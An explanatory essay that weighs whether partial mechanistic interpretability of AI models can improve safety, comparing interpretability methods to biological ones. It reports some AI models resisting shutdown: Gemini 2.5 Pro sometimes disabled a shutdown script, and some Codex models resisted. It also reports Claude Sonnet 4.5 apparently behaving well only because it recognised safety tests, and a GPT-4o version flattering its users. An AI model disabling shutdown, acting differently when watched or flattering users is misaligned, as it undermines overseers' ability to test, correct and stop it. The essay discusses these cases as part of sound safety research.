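# The Biology Analogy in Interpretability: Can Partial Understanding of AI Models Make Them Safer?

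## What do skeptics of interpretability doubt?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. The field exists because nobody designs those computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design the training process that produces a capable network, but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that make it capable. Many safety researchers hope that understanding these mechanisms will help to show whether a model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is safe to use. Skeptics answer that the models are too complex for anyone to reverse engineer. Defenders of the field often point to biology in reply, since medicine works even though nobody has fully explained a living cell. Skeptics have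 different doubts, and how well this reply works depends on which doubt it is meant to answer.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Some of the numbers in it, the weights, stay fixed once training ends. The others, the activations, are the results that the network computes from the weights on a given input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard University, trained a network small enough to show both. Its task was to return the absolute value of each number it received, that is, the number without its minus sign. For each input x the trained network used two neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. Here the function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.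 In essence, one neuron had an input weight of 1, the other had an input weight of −1, and the output added the two activations together:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For an input of −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. For an input of 5, the activations are 5 and 0. The weights are the same in both cases, and anyone who reads them can tell what the network will do with any number. A large language model may have trillions of weights, and nobody can read them in the same way.

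Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but in language models a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Concepts seem instead to correspond to features, which are patterns of activation that usually involve many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to the field, gives a toy example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 active together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Neuron 1 is active for both "cat" and "chair", so identifying the concept requires knowing which other neuron is active.

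Patterns also let a network store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this by representing red, green and blue as arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. Projecting a point onto the red arrow measures how much red it contains. Pure green gives red and blue readings of cos 120° = −1/2, which a ReLU turns into zero, so all three readings are correct. A mixture of full red and full green gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for each, half the true value. This error is called interference, and it stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw training produce such arrangements when they gave a small network five features and only two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other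 three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. In the color example, it would take in two activations and return three numbers, one for each color. A transcoder also uses such a list, but to rebuild a layer's output from its input. Nobody knows a real model's features beforehand, so researchers label an entry in the list by looking at the texts that make it active. A label that fits is weak evidence by itself. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it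 well. They also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Stronger evidence comes from intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used intervention to test a circuit, a set of connected features that carry out a computation. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote that answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

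### What complete reverse engineering would require

The Dallas circuit explains one answer to one prompt. Complete reverse engineering would explain all of a network's computation in this way, leaving out nothing important. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. A complete account needs parts that add up to the whole network, and current methods do not produce such parts. They cite an experiment on OpenAI's model GPT-4 in which researchers replaced some of the model's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Another gap is that features describe activations, while the weights implement the mechanisms, and researchers have given little attention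 to how the weights give rise to the activations.

Engineers do meet the full standard for programs they write themselves. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its builders could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would alter the program's behavior.

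Testers can observe a model only on the inputs they try, but safety researchers wanted assurances that would cover every input. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wanted confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They proposed to identify and list every feature in a network. Someone with the full list would be much closer to showing that circuits of a certain kind do not exist, and might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Superposition therefore mattered to them for safety as well as for science, because a list of neurons would already be a list of features if each feature had its own neuron.

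### The case against reverse engineering

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken picture of neural networks. It classes them as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak, nonlinear connections, whereas the word "mechanism" suggests clockwork that one can take apart and follow gear by gear. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Both fields study higher-level patterns because the behavior depends on how the parts work together. As evidence that this is also true of neural networks, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep the same overall behavior after researchers remove entire layers. They add that people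 cannot explain many of their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the next, and that it is only an assumption that networks contain reasoning steps a human could understand.

The Dallas experiment shows that the assumption holds in at least one case, but not how often it holds. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the experiment, are close to the skeptics on the general point. They call the complexity behind even simple answers their most consistent finding, and suspect that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

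Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights of one fill terabytes, or trillions of bytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, under a thousand bytes. The explanation would have to be a billion times shorter than the weights. If a text that short could capture what the model does, they say, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller and cheaper, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem ages ago.

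This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single behavior. The Dallas circuit can be described in one sentence, and that sentence isn't meant to replace the model. Useful explanations also don't all have to fit in one person's memory. The list of features that Elhage and colleagues had in mind could have many millions of entries and still be useful, provided that it was complete and software could search it.

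Skeptics also doubt that interpretability can give a complete account of a model. A summary keeps the common patterns and drops the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's size goes into the long tail of unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. An account that is right about nearly everything a model does may therefore miss the rare behavior that matters for safety, which makes it hard to rule out danger. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who look for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. Evidence from sparse autoencoders gives this worry some support. A sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that other researchers could predict much of that part from the original activations, which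 suggests that the method misses real structure and not only noise. Researchers don't know whether this structure includes anything dangerous.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of interpretability research and millions of dollars have yielded "roughly nonexistent" returns. They say a series of findings caused brief excitement and then failed to hold up. They also note that Google DeepMind, long a leading center of this research, deprioritized its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after disappointing results.

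Despite these doubts, Hendrycks and Hiscott favor one way of working on the inside of models: representation engineering, a "top-down" approach that Hendrycks helped develop. Its practitioners look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns without first working out the circuits that produce them. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the method has already made models more honest and harder to attack.

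### A pessimistic lesson from biology

Skeptics also draw on biology. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022), who has a research background in biological and social science, argues that evolution and the brain are the best reference class for large neural networks, meaning the similar cases that should set expectations. He argues that the behavior of such systems is often computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn their future state is to let them run. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead because a simplified model lets them skip the steps in between. Park relies on ecologists who think that ecosystems are irreducible because their many components interact and keep creating conditions that nobody could have listed in advance. He considers the same plausible for an advanced AI that acts in the world.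 If so, the most efficient way to predict what it will do would be to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and data about its internals would not provide a shortcut.

Park cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. He describes the $1.6 billion project as an attempt at a causally accurate, predictive model of the brain, and he blames its failure on irreducibility. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whom Park quotes, said at the time that the project was a waste of money and bound to fail, but for a different reason. He thought the goal of a larger-scale brain simulation was "radically premature", which leaves open that a later attempt might succeed. Park has more faith in coarse models, which ignore most of the detail. A famous success is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring. Such precise predictions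 are rare, though, and each covers very little. For AI safety, Park would rather trust simple measures such as limits on the actions a system can take.

Erik Jenner objected in a comment on the post that safety does not always require detailed predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might likewise find a computation in a model that appears to check whether the model is still being tested, change its result, and see the model start to misbehave. Jenner called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out. Park conceded that neuroscientists have had some success in interpreting coarse-grained information, but remained "somewhat pessimistic" about doing the same for AI.

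Jenner's objection seems right, though limited. Irreducibility, which Park presents as plausible but does not prove for neural networks, would prevent exact long-term forecasts of a model's behavior. Researchers could still learn that a particular mechanism exists and what happens when it changes.

### Possible, useful, in time

Three separate doubts run through these arguments, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

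Theory does not show that complexity and compression make complete understanding impossible. Shi and colleagues review mathematical results on how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover the features packed into it. With a suitable method, the width needs to grow only about in proportion to the number of features active at once. But these results assume the features' directions are known, and in a trained network researchers have to estimate them. Even Park grants that a detailed causal understanding "may be theoretically achievable" with enough time and computing power.

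The reply from biology addresses a different question, which is whether partial understanding is useful. The loss of rare cases and the field's few practical results both count against its usefulness. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made this criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, two years before Hendrycks and Hiscott. Richard Ngo objected that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair defense of basic research, but it could be used to excuse almost any field from showing results. Potts (2025), who works in the field, offers a more specific defense in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, listing cases in which analysis of a network's internals led to better network designs. On safety, he sides with the skeptics. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o turned out to flatter its users extremely, people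 noticed it from the model's behavior and corrected it through further training and new instructions. As far as is publicly known, analysis of the model's circuits played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025, near a low point for the field. Astral Codex Ten describes a revival since then, in which Anthropic used several interpretability methods to examine its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are also less skeptical about usefulness than their title suggests. Researchers can find and strengthen a pattern associated with honesty while most of the network remains unexplained, and doing so uses limited knowledge of a model's internals for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the demand to build that knowledge up from circuits.

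The remaining doubt is whether interpretability will advance quickly enough. In the essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott set out to answer, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would have to be, and warn that each new generation of models tends to bring a large jump in complexity. One of their examples is a success by researchers at the laboratory Transluce, who examined a small language model that took 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity linked to the September 11 attacks, and to dates and Bible verses, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed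 that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares value such research and would still like to see a billion dollars spent on it, but they doubt that the knowledge will come soon enough.

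## How does the reply from biology go?

Interpretability researchers first used the comparison with biology to plan research, and people later used it to answer skeptics. Some of its defenders draw much stronger conclusions from it than others do, and skeptics have their own biological examples.

### From cell theory to the biology of a language model

An early source is *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. They observe that several sciences changed when new instruments showed finer detail. X-ray crystallography, for example, let scientists see DNA and led to the molecular revolution. Such a change gives scientists new things to study as well as more precision, so cellular biology "isn't just more careful zoology".

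Olah and his co-authors hoped for a similar change in the study of neural networks, and they modeled three claims on cell theory: features are the basic units of a network; weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. One of their circuits, from networks that classify images, detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the two.

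Cell theory is an instructive model partly because some of it was wrong. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Theory of Cells as Basic Units of Life*, Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann declared in the 1830s that plants and animals consist of cells. They also thought that each cell starts as a nucleus and the rest of the cell forms around it. In the 1850s Robert Remak showed that cells come from the division of other cells, but biologists still accept that cells are the basic units of life.

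*Zoom In* also borrowed a standard of evidence from natural science. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks, others by user studies. Olah and his co-authors suggested studying a network empirically, like an organism, and making claims about it that an experiment could prove false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. However, a claim about one circuit covers far less than a claim about the network's overall behavior.

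A year later, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) extended the comparison from cells to whole bodies. Olah described interpretability as a kind of alien biology and compared its researchers to the anatomists who performed the first dissections. Researchers find structure in networks at several scales. The weights in a network's later layers form distinctive patterns, which he likened to tissues. Some components specialize in a task, as brain regions do, and he compared features and circuits to tiny veins. Olah called the post a rough note, admitted that it favored work he had taken part in, and considered these analogies weaker than the known connections between deep learning and physics.

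In March 2025, a major study used the comparison in its title, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model." Lindsey and colleagues liken their tools to the microscope and propose that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. They present this as a hypothesis and warn against taking it too literally. Biologists can define a cell, but the concept of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

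### A simple process with intricate products

The central parallel in that study concerns origins. Evolution is simple in principle: organisms vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more offspring than others. Nobody designed the immune system that resulted. Training is simple in principle too. Networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that measures the network's error on some examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

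new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. Applying this rule many times produced the circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the rule contains nothing about states or capitals.

In a lecture at Stanford, Joshua Batson, who worked on the study with Lindsey and colleagues, said that interpretability is to neural networks what biology is to living things. In both cases, a process produces something complex, and scientists can study how the result works. He also compared a model to a plant, with the architecture as its scaffold, the data as its nutrients, and the measure of error as the sun it grows toward. Amodei uses a similar image in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and credits Olah with the idea that developers grow these systems more than they build them. A gardener chooses the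 species, the water and the trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

Evolution and gradient descent differ in some ways. Evolution itself produced the repeated segments and symmetry of animal bodies, but Olah notes that engineers usually design the equivalent in image networks, by using the same weights at many positions in the picture. Evolution also depends on random mutations and takes generations, whereas gradient descent calculates which direction to change every weight at every step.

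These differences do little to weaken the analogy as a reply to skeptics. A larger difficulty is that systems with similar origins can still turn out very different. Gradient descent might have produced a tangle with no parts that a person could recognize, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect, and researchers can only find out by looking inside the models. Olah reports that the same features and circuits form repeatedly in separate networks, and he compares this to convergent evolution, as when dolphins and bats independently evolved echolocation. The comparison is loose, as he admits, because echolocation is an ability, while a feature is internal. Two unrelated organisms that evolved to use the same chemical would be a closer parallel. If such repetition is common, understanding one model will often help researchers understand the next, much as research on one species often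 helps with another.

### The argument in steps

The plainest reply from biology is in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay against interpretability. The commenter, a self-described junior researcher in the field, pointed out that medicine has achieved things that would have seemed unimaginable years earlier, even though living systems remain mysterious in many ways. The example was cancer immunotherapy, in which doctors redirect a patient's immune system against a tumor. The commenter added that people soon take such treatments for granted and so become too skeptical of young sciences like interpretability.

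The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced organisms, and training produces neural networks, without anyone designing the mechanisms inside them. Nobody has a complete account of the mechanisms in either case.
2. Biologists' partial understanding of organisms has been enough to prevent, diagnose and treat many diseases.
3. Neural networks resemble organisms in the respects that made this possible. They contain mechanisms that researchers can find, test and change while the rest stays unexplained.
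4. Therefore, partial understanding of neural networks can probably help to make them safer.

The argument needs little more than premise 2 to rebut the view that a system is useless to study until someone understands all of it, because medicine is evidence against that view. But few skeptics hold it. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which leaves most of a model unexplained. As a prediction about AI, the argument depends on premise 3, which the comparison with medicine cannot establish. Networks might have few separable mechanisms, or researchers might understand many mechanisms and still miss the ones that matter for safety.

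As a reason to believe premise 3, the commenter suggested that researchers might find the part of an AI system that holds its goals and change them there, without reverse engineering the rest. The commenter saw promise in a study in which researchers understood and controlled a network trained to solve mazes.

Charbel-Raphaël had doubted that researchers could recognize danger at this level. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean only that the network can recognize guns, and researchers can infer little about the danger of what atoms form together from the danger of single atoms. The commenter partly agreed, saying that the phenomena that matter for safety may belong to something like a nervous system, while researchers are still studying something like biochemistry. But the commenter added that biochemistry has turned out to be hugely relevant to neuroscience. A reply in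 the same thread used computers to argue the opposite. Engineers study transistors to make computers faster, but they make software safer by other means, such as automatic testing, standards and antivirus programs. Both examples are sound, and it remains open whether circuits are more like biochemistry or more like transistors. The analogy with biology assumes that they are more like biochemistry.

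### Worth doing, useful for safety, able to certify

A modest conclusion from these premises is that interpretability research is worth doing. A stronger one is that it will produce knowledge that helps with safety, and the strongest is that it can certify a model as safe.

Potts uses biology to support the modest conclusion. To skeptics who think no one will ever be able to explain the best models, he answers that biologists study harder systems and seem undaunted, so "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists". His reason, that people designed and built neural networks themselves, fits poorly with the idea that developers grow models more than they build them. Developers design the architecture and the training, which is not the same as designing the mechanisms.

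Other skeptics tell Potts that AI is a branch of engineering and needs results, not theories. He compares them to epidemiologists who believe they can do without genetics. Others cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that analysis can lead to simple methods that scale. For example, researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with better ones, which helped models handle much longer texts.

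These answers defend the science without showing that it makes AI safer, and Potts does not claim that they do. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest heavily in interpretability to prepare for when such tests begin to fail.

Amodei argues for the stronger conclusion that interpretability will help with safety. He writes that it is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves the ability to look inside models and diagnose their problems. When he wrote, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, researchers had identified at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts. Lindsey and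 colleagues make a more cautious claim about safety, that their methods can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answers do not show.

Amodei's long-term hope comes closer to certification. He wants a checkup like a brain scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers could then work like a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment. He also suggests that seeing inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Blocking them all would require knowing far more than 3% of a model's concepts. Even the checkup would fall short of certification, because a test that finds most problems will still pass some models that have problems.

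Elhage and colleagues needed a full list of features to get the assurance they hoped for about every input. Medicine doesn't support the idea that partial understanding could provide the same assurance, and neither Potts nor Amodei claims that it could.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic position

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had turned away from complete reverse engineering. They attributed the field's successes so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". They listed obstacles to a more complete understanding, including the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders and the tendency of networks to repair themselves. When a researcher removes a component, other components may partly take over its work, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what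 the removed component did. They still regard complete reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and do not want work on it to stop.

The alternative from Nanda and colleagues starts from a concrete safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", a test on a current model that measures progress toward the goal. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted an activation pattern linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything they obtained from sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues comment that "partial understanding sufficed".

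Another of their examples relied on a model's written reasoning rather than its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and had been told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could have been a sign of a drive to preserve itself. The DeepMind team read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. The Gemini case supports the view that incomplete explanations are useful, but not the more specific view that useful explanations have to come from circuits.

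Critics attack the pragmatic position on behalf of basic science. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* rejects it as a compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Nanda and colleagues recognize that metrics can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could do very well on a test and miss strategic deception. A commenter on their post objected that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team grants that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They expect plenty of it to happen anyway because researchers enjoy it.

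In an interview with Wiblin about the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to certify them with the "robust guarantees" that some people want. He added that the field had already achieved things that were "genuinely useful for safety". In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Biology from the top down, and physics

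Skeptics also use the life sciences to argue for studying models from the top down. Fisher's account of sex ratios, which Park praised, requires no knowledge of what happens inside a cell. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the same argument from psychology.

Such examples show that biology gives no reason to prefer circuits to higher-level patterns, but they don't show that higher-level patterns are preferable either. Fisher explained why natural selection keeps the ratio of males to females even, and geneticists explained how chromosomes determine the sex of a human embryo. Neither explanation makes the other unnecessary. Olah's list of analogies also includes high-level ones, and one compares a model to an ecosystem in which features compete like species. Biology therefore supports work at several levels, but it can't show which level matters most for AI safety.

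*Interpretability through two lenses* proposes physics as a further guide. The post complains that the biological approach makes a complicated object more complicated, because researchers attach extra networks to a model and end up with millions of features and an astronomical number of possible circuits. Physicists have sometimes done the opposite. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, and yet a short equation relates the quantities that matter for many purposes:

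PV = NkT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. One can use this equation without tracking individual molecules. The post's author hopes for laws of this kind for language models, and cites evidence that different networks follow similar paths during training and learn to represent the world in similar ways. The author concedes that such laws might be less directly usable than knowledge of a circuit.

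A commenter objected that safety problems are usually too narrow for this approach. If a one-sentence rhyme can make a leading model break its rules, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will not reveal the failure that developers need to prevent, just as the temperature of a gas does not reveal one unusual molecule. The author replied that the physics analogy was only meant to encourage a complementary approach, and that features and circuits remain useful. The objection seems right for rare failures. Laws like those in physics would be better suited to broad questions, such as whether larger models will acquire new abilities.

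### Many local explanations

The gas equation also shows that a short summary of an enormous system is sometimes possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an advanced model can be summarized this way, because the summary would have to compress it a billionfold. Biology suggests doing without such a summary.

Physiologists explain the human body through many separate accounts, such as one of how the heart pumps and another of how blood clots. Each account uses the level of detail that suits its subject, from molecules to whole organs. Together they are much too long for anyone to remember, but a doctor treating a clotting disorder needs only some of them. Interpretability researchers have worked this way since *Zoom In*, which deliberately made small claims about single circuits. Lindsey and colleagues likewise present separate case studies rather than a general theory of their model.

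Local explanations also need much less compression. Many neurons in an image network may detect the same shape at different angles, so one description covers them all. Olah reports that recognizing such repetition can make circuits in the early layers as much as 50 times simpler. That is far less than a factor of a billion, but it is enough to help a person understand those circuits.

A weakness of this answer is that local explanations can leave gaps. Nanda and colleagues think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behavior, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest. This matches Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases. An accurate explanation of one circuit can be useful without a summary of the whole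 model, but it doesn't rule out problems in the parts nobody has examined, just as a healthy heart doesn't rule out a lung tumor.

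## Which methods of biology have counterparts in interpretability?

Biologists have learned much of what they know by staining living things, damaging them and moving their parts around. Interpretability researchers do similar things to neural networks, but none of their methods matches its biological counterpart exactly. An experiment that would be conclusive in a mouse may not be conclusive in a model.

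### Stains and biomarkers

Most tissue is nearly transparent, so a microscope alone shows little of it. Microscopists add dyes that stick to some substances and not others. In the 1870s Camillo Golgi found a stain that blackened only a few of the neurons in a slice of brain, but blackened those completely, so that individual cells could be distinguished from the neurons around them.

A sparse autoencoder does a comparable job on activations by picking out the few features that are active on a given text. A microscopist can choose a dye for what it binds to, but an autoencoder learns its features in training, and they depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had them.

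Stains can mislead too. For years, electron microscopists saw folded membranes inside bacteria and named them mesosomes. The folds were damage from the chemicals used to prepare the samples, and they disappeared when biologists froze the bacteria rapidly instead. Interpretability researchers can do an equivalent check by looking for the same feature with a differently trained autoencoder, and then intervening on it.

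Doctors also use biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a condition. Damaged heart muscle leaks the protein troponin into the blood, so a raised level points to a heart attack. The counterpart in interpretability is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations on statements labeled true or false, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

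Troponin tests for heart attacks and probes for neural networks both rely on correlation. Removing troponin from the blood would not repair the heart, and a probe may pick up information that the network contains but never uses. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention, though they accept that a correlation can be good enough if it holds in the cases where people will rely on it. Probes are riskier in one respect, because doctors know where troponin comes from, while a probe has so many activations to draw on that it can easily fit a coincidence in its training examples. A probe also finds only properties that somebody has thought of and labeled. However, a simple linear probe identifies a direction in the activations, and researchers can shift the activations along that direction to see whether the model's behavior changes, whereas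 doctors cannot test the cause of a heart attack by injecting troponin.

### Removing, replacing and stimulating parts

To find out what a gene does, geneticists can breed knockout mice, in which the gene does not work, and compare them with normal mice. The counterpart in interpretability is ablation, which removes a component's contribution while the model runs. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text.

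Ablation removes a component from a trained network for the length of a run, so it resembles a surgical lesion or a fast-acting drug more than a gene knockout. A knockout mouse grows up without the gene, and the true counterpart would be training the network again without the component. Both ablations and knockouts are hard to interpret when a part has several functions. Some genes have multiple unrelated effects, which biologists call pleiotropy, and *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares these genes to neurons that respond to unrelated things. Deleting either one can cause damage in several places.

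In a rescue experiment, a geneticist who has knocked out a gene puts a working copy back. If the lost trait returns, the missing gene caused the defect, rather than accidental damage. The working copy can come from another species. In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse used a human gene to rescue yeast cells that could not divide.

In patching, researchers similarly copy activations from one run of a model into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers run the first prompt, insert a component's activation from the second, and check whether the answer moves from Paris toward Rome. If it does, the component carries information that differs between the prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers can also send the copied activation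 to only one other component while everything else receives the original, which is more selective than most rescue experiments. Another difference is that the donor and recipient are the same network with the same weights, so patching is more like grafting tissue taken from an animal at one time into the same animal at another time.

Biologists also learn from adding activity. In a 1995 overexpression experiment, Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies where it is normally off, and eyes grew on the flies' wings and legs. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on them to make them fire within milliseconds. The equivalent in a network is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a feature while a model generates text and observe how the text changes. Optogenetics is closer to steering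 than overexpression is, because its effects are also fast and reversible.

A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times per second, but steering has no natural lower limit. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the network in the opposite direction instead of only silencing the feature. An unusually strong push in either direction can also produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Overexpression has the same problem, since a cell that makes far too much of a protein may behave in ways that the normal amount would not cause.

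### Comparing species and mapping connections

A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain corresponding bones because all three animals inherited them from a common ancestor. Olah suggests that comparing networks is a kind of comparative anatomy, and that following one network through training is like developmental anatomy. But two networks trained separately have no common ancestor, so a feature that appears in both is a case of convergence. Inheritance can explain shared features only when developers make several models by further training the same original.

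Some differences between networks have no obvious biological equivalent. Olah found that every image network he studied had detectors for places where fine texture meets coarse texture. In some of the largest networks, these detectors had split into more specialized types. He compared this to a family tree of species, a bigger ecosystem with more niches, and the duplication of a whole genome, but thought none of these fit exactly.

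Biologists also save effort by concentrating on a few species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, so that tools and results accumulate. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent network to study. The ideal network would be open to everyone, need little compute to run and be representative of many others. Its training data would be public, and there would be several versions trained from different random starting points. Researchers have mostly used models that meet only some of these conditions, such as OpenAI's older GPT-2. As with mice, findings from these models may not apply to the systems people most want to understand.

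Neuroscientists also draw wiring diagrams. In 1986 biologists published one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, after tracing the connections through thousands of electron microscope images. Lindsey and colleagues compare their mapping of a language model to this kind of work. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led from one prompt to one output and how strongly each influenced the next.

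The comparison between attribution graphs and wiring diagrams is loose. A wiring diagram shows connections that exist whatever the animal is doing, so it is closer to a network's weights, which developers have from the start. An attribution graph is more like a record of which connections carried signals during a single action.

Olah also suggests comparing neural networks to the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. Biologists have simplified gene networks by looking for small recurring patterns, such as the toggle switch, in which two genes suppress each other. Olah sees a version of the toggle switch in the image circuit that separates left-facing from right-facing dogs. Many of the classic methods for finding such patterns assume that each part connects to only a few others, which is not normally true of a neural network.

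| In biology | In a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Staining | Sparse autoencoder | The features depend on the autoencoder's training |
| Biomarker | Probe | Researchers often don't know why the signal is there |
| Gene knockout | Ablation | The network loses the part only after training |
| Rescue or transplant | Patching | Donor and recipient are the same network |
| Overexpression, optogenetics | Steering | Activity can go below zero |
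| Comparative anatomy | Comparison across models | Most similarities do not come from a common ancestor |
| Wiring diagram | Attribution graph | The graph covers one prompt |

### The Dallas example in full

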